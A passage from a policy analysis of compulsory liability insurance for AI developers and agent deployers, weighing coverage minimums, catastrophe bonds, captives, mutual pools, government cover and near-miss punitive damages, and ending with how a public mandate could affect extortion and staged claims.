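The firm's care depends on the sum of its own assets and its insurance cover, because it could lose the assets and it pays a premium based on the insurer's risk of having to pay out. It takes basic care once the total reaches about $3.3 million and strong care once it exceeds about $8 million. A $1 million minimum for cover would not change such a small firm's precautions, even though it would look like a serious requirement.

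A deployer's minimum coverage should therefore depend on how much its agent can lose. A single minimum for all firms would be too low for the wholesaler and would make a shop whose agent can spend only $5,000 pay for coverage it doesn't need.

Weil would have regulators estimate the maximum harm a developer's system is likely to cause, which would require better ways to test models. California's SB 53 offers a simpler starting point. Its main duties apply to large developers with revenue above $500 million, and it defines a catastrophe as an incident that injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage (MultiState, 2025). Trout's $2 billion would cover twice that amount, but only a small part of the damage in the worst cases.

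The market may not be able to supply even that much. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at 6% to 10% of the limit per year. Above about $500 million, Trout expects the market to fail. By comparison, ordinary cyber policies usually cost 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, and a site with one nuclear reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.22% of the limit. At 10%, a developer would pay $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover. The richest developers could afford that, but a new competitor might not.

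*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes raising some of the money from investors through catastrophe bonds. The investors put money into a separate company, which invests it safely. The developer pays them a yearly return, and they lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. The paper assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors for uncertainty, so the developer pays 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million.

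That is at most $100 million per developer, far less than Trout's minimum. Raising $2 billion for one developer at the same rates would cost $200 million to $280 million a year. Investors might also be wary because an AI disaster would probably bring down their technology shares at the same time. The bonds therefore look more like a supplement to insurance than a replacement for it. Reti co-founded a company that measures AI risk, so Reti may benefit if investors adopt the idea.

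### Who may provide the cover

Many large companies own a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can guarantee that money is available for victims, but it hardly changes the parent's incentives. If a developer worth $300 billion put $2 billion into a captive and then lost it to a claim, the group would be $2 billion poorer, just as if it had no insurance. Managers who underestimated the risk would also control the insurer that was supposed to correct their estimate.

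Trout would therefore bar captives that insure only their parent. If such captives were allowed, the largest developers would leave the insurance market, and smaller ones might find no insurer willing to cover them. Trout cites the legal scholar Anat Lior's argument that insurance can help competition because small companies struggle to spread their risks. A mandate that only the largest developers could satisfy would reduce competition.

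The nuclear precedent, the Price-Anderson Act, is more permissive. As reproduced by OpenJurist, it allows the first layer of protection to include self-insurance on terms the regulator sets. This makes sense if the law mainly aims to compensate victims and relies on a separate agency for safety, but less so if insurers are supposed to improve safety.

Weil and Trout disagree about how much competition there should be among insurers. Weil expects competition to produce accurate prices, because an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims. Those losses may come too late to correct prices for rare disasters. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion claim. The break-even premium is $20 million a year, but an insurer that charges $10 million has a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and it could take most of its rivals' customers in that time.

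Trout prefers a mutual owned by the developers it insures. It would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers to assess risks. Members would also have a reason to watch one another, since they would all pay for a careless member's disaster. If the developers didn't form a mutual, the government would threaten to make insurers create a joint pool and charge higher premiums. Trout expects the pool to do less to prevent losses than a mutual would, but more than competing insurers would.

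A mutual of five or six developers would bring together fierce rivals, who may not want to show one another their safety failures. They could also set terms that make it hard for a new competitor to join. Afroze says that AI pools would need limited protection from antitrust law, since competitors would be agreeing on prices and standards. Legislators who grant that protection should at least guarantee new developers the right to join on the same terms. With so few members, the mutual would also need reinsurance (insurance for the insurer), because one $2 billion claim would cost each of five members $400 million.

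### Who pays above the limit

Some harms would exceed any cover a legislator could require. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. An insurer whose policy pays at most $2 billion gains nothing from a precaution that turns a $200 billion disaster into a $100 billion one, because it pays $2 billion either way.

Shared residual liability would make other developers pay the damages that the developer who caused the harm couldn't. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a version modelled on the state associations that protect policyholders when an insurer fails. Suppose a developer causes $50 billion of harm and can pay $10 billion. Four others would each have to pay $10 billion of the rest, which would give them a strong reason to object if they saw it taking reckless risks. But a rival they had no power to stop could ruin them, unless the scheme also let them inspect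 that rival.

The government could also provide the cover and charge for it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory scheme with fees that reflect each developer's risk. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate that risk. A scoring method called Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers even when nobody could check them. Respondents would predict one another's answers, and answers that proved more common than predicted would score higher. The estimates might still be inaccurate if the experts shared a blind spot or a financial interest in low fees.

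Free or flat-rate government cover would be much worse for safety, because a developer would save nothing by becoming safer. Michigan's old fuel tank fund had the same defect. Tran also asks why taxpayers should support a private technology whose public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines or clean energy.

Legislators could instead cap liability, as Congress did for nuclear reactors. A cap would make insurance cheaper and easier to find. Weil rejects one for AI because it helps arrange compensation but does nothing to deter the worst disasters. Trout is less worried about a high cap because developers and insurers may not do much more to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $50 billion one.

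Weil would deal with the largest risks through punitive damages after near misses. If an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk it had created as well as for the harm. The size of the harm these damages can account for depends on how many near misses occur for every catastrophe. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses, they can account for a harm 1,000 times the largest insurable one. If $2 billion is insurable, that is $2 trillion, but with ten near misses it is only $20 billion. Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that some disasters may give no warning.

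### The case against a mandate

Critics such as Schwarcz and Wolff, in a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, doubt that insurers can price the risk. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had a loss record, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. He argues that insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage, and can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate. Policies would run for a year, and a major change, such as a new training run or the release of a model's weights, would trigger a new assessment.

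Trout's review of past disasters partly supports this reply. Life insurers had included pandemics in their models and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Insurers seem able to cope with a danger despite poor data, but only if they have thought of it beforehand. Trout suggests requiring them to search regularly for new threats. That would help, but AI is likely to keep producing dangers that nobody has listed, and a mandate limited to named catastrophes wouldn't cover them.

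A second objection is that firms will buy only the legal minimum. Most firms probably will, especially those with few assets, so the size of the minimum matters more than it would in a voluntary market. Raising the minimum over time would partly address this, but legislators may neglect to do so, and inflation and more powerful agents would then erode the protection. The nuclear law requires an inflation adjustment every five years. A mandate for agents could do the same or tie the minimum to how much an agent can spend.

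Premiums may also fail to reflect how much care the insured party takes. Trout replies that even crude premiums discourage excessive use, and that insurers can refuse to cover a developer that lacks particular safeguards. This reply is convincing for a few large developers whose insurer has billions at stake, but much less so for thousands of small deployers. Unless insurers can verify small deployers' care cheaply, requiring them to buy insurance is mainly a way to compensate victims.

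The last objection is that a mandate would displace direct regulation. Politicians might decide that insurers were handling the problem, and the government might never develop its own expertise. Insurers might also lobby to limit their customers' liability. Trout replies that lawyers for victims lobby too, and cites a study of American liability reforms that found insurers had surprisingly little influence. Private rules can also lead to public ones, as when insurers pressed for compulsory airbags.

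Weil's plan would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and would keep public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums don't reflect. This seems the better answer because it gives regulators information and a clear responsibility. The nuclear industry also suggests that insurance and regulation can coexist, since reactor owners have been both insured and regulated for decades.

### What attackers could learn from a mandate

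Firms can keep voluntary insurance policies secret, but if the law made every firm with a payment agent carry $1 million of cover, criminals would know that each law-abiding firm had at least that much. They would know almost the exact amount if most firms bought only the minimum. No study seems to have measured how this would affect attacks on AI agents, so what follows is inference from Perdikakis's bargaining model and the reasoning about manufactured claims.

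A thief who tricks an agent into sending money gains nothing from this information, since cover doesn't affect how much the agent can send. An extortionist may gain or lose, depending on what the compulsory policy pays for. Suppose refusing a demand would cost the wholesaler $1 million, including $0.4 million in damages owed to suppliers whose prices the criminal would publish. If the firm has ample cash, the most it would pay is:

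| Compulsory cover | Largest ransom the firm would pay |
|---|---|
| None | $1 million |
| $0.4 million for liability to suppliers | $0.6 million |
| The same, plus $0.5 million for a ransom | $1.1 million |
| $0.5 million for a ransom only | $1.5 million |

Publicity therefore helps a firm with compulsory liability cover, since a criminal who knows about the cover has less reason to hold out for $1 million. It hurts a firm with compulsory ransom cover, because criminals don't have to look for the policy. A firm that had illegally failed to insure would be especially badly off, because the criminal would assume it had cover and demand more than it was willing to pay.

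The benefit of liability-only cover could disappear if the insurer helped pay the ransom to avoid paying the suppliers' $0.4 million. The statute should therefore exclude ransoms from the compulsory policy and forbid its insurer from contributing to them.

A public minimum does more to encourage manufactured claims, because a fraudster could count on $1 million of cover even at a firm with few assets, without checking whether it had a policy. Honest victims benefit from the same certainty, so lowering the minimum would be a poor remedy. Afroze's pools would be especially exposed to staged failures because they would pay victims without requiring proof of fault. But a pool covering a whole sector would receive every claim in it, so it would be more likely than competing insurers to detect repeat claimants.

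A public $2 billion minimum would reveal much less about the leading developers. Criminals already know these companies are rich, and a policy that pays only third parties wouldn't increase the ransom the companies could pay.

Regulators need to publish only the minimum coverage required. They could keep a confidential register of policies, check it against the list of firms that must insure, and give a victim the insurer's name only after a documented loss. Criminals would still know the minimum, but not which firms had bought more.
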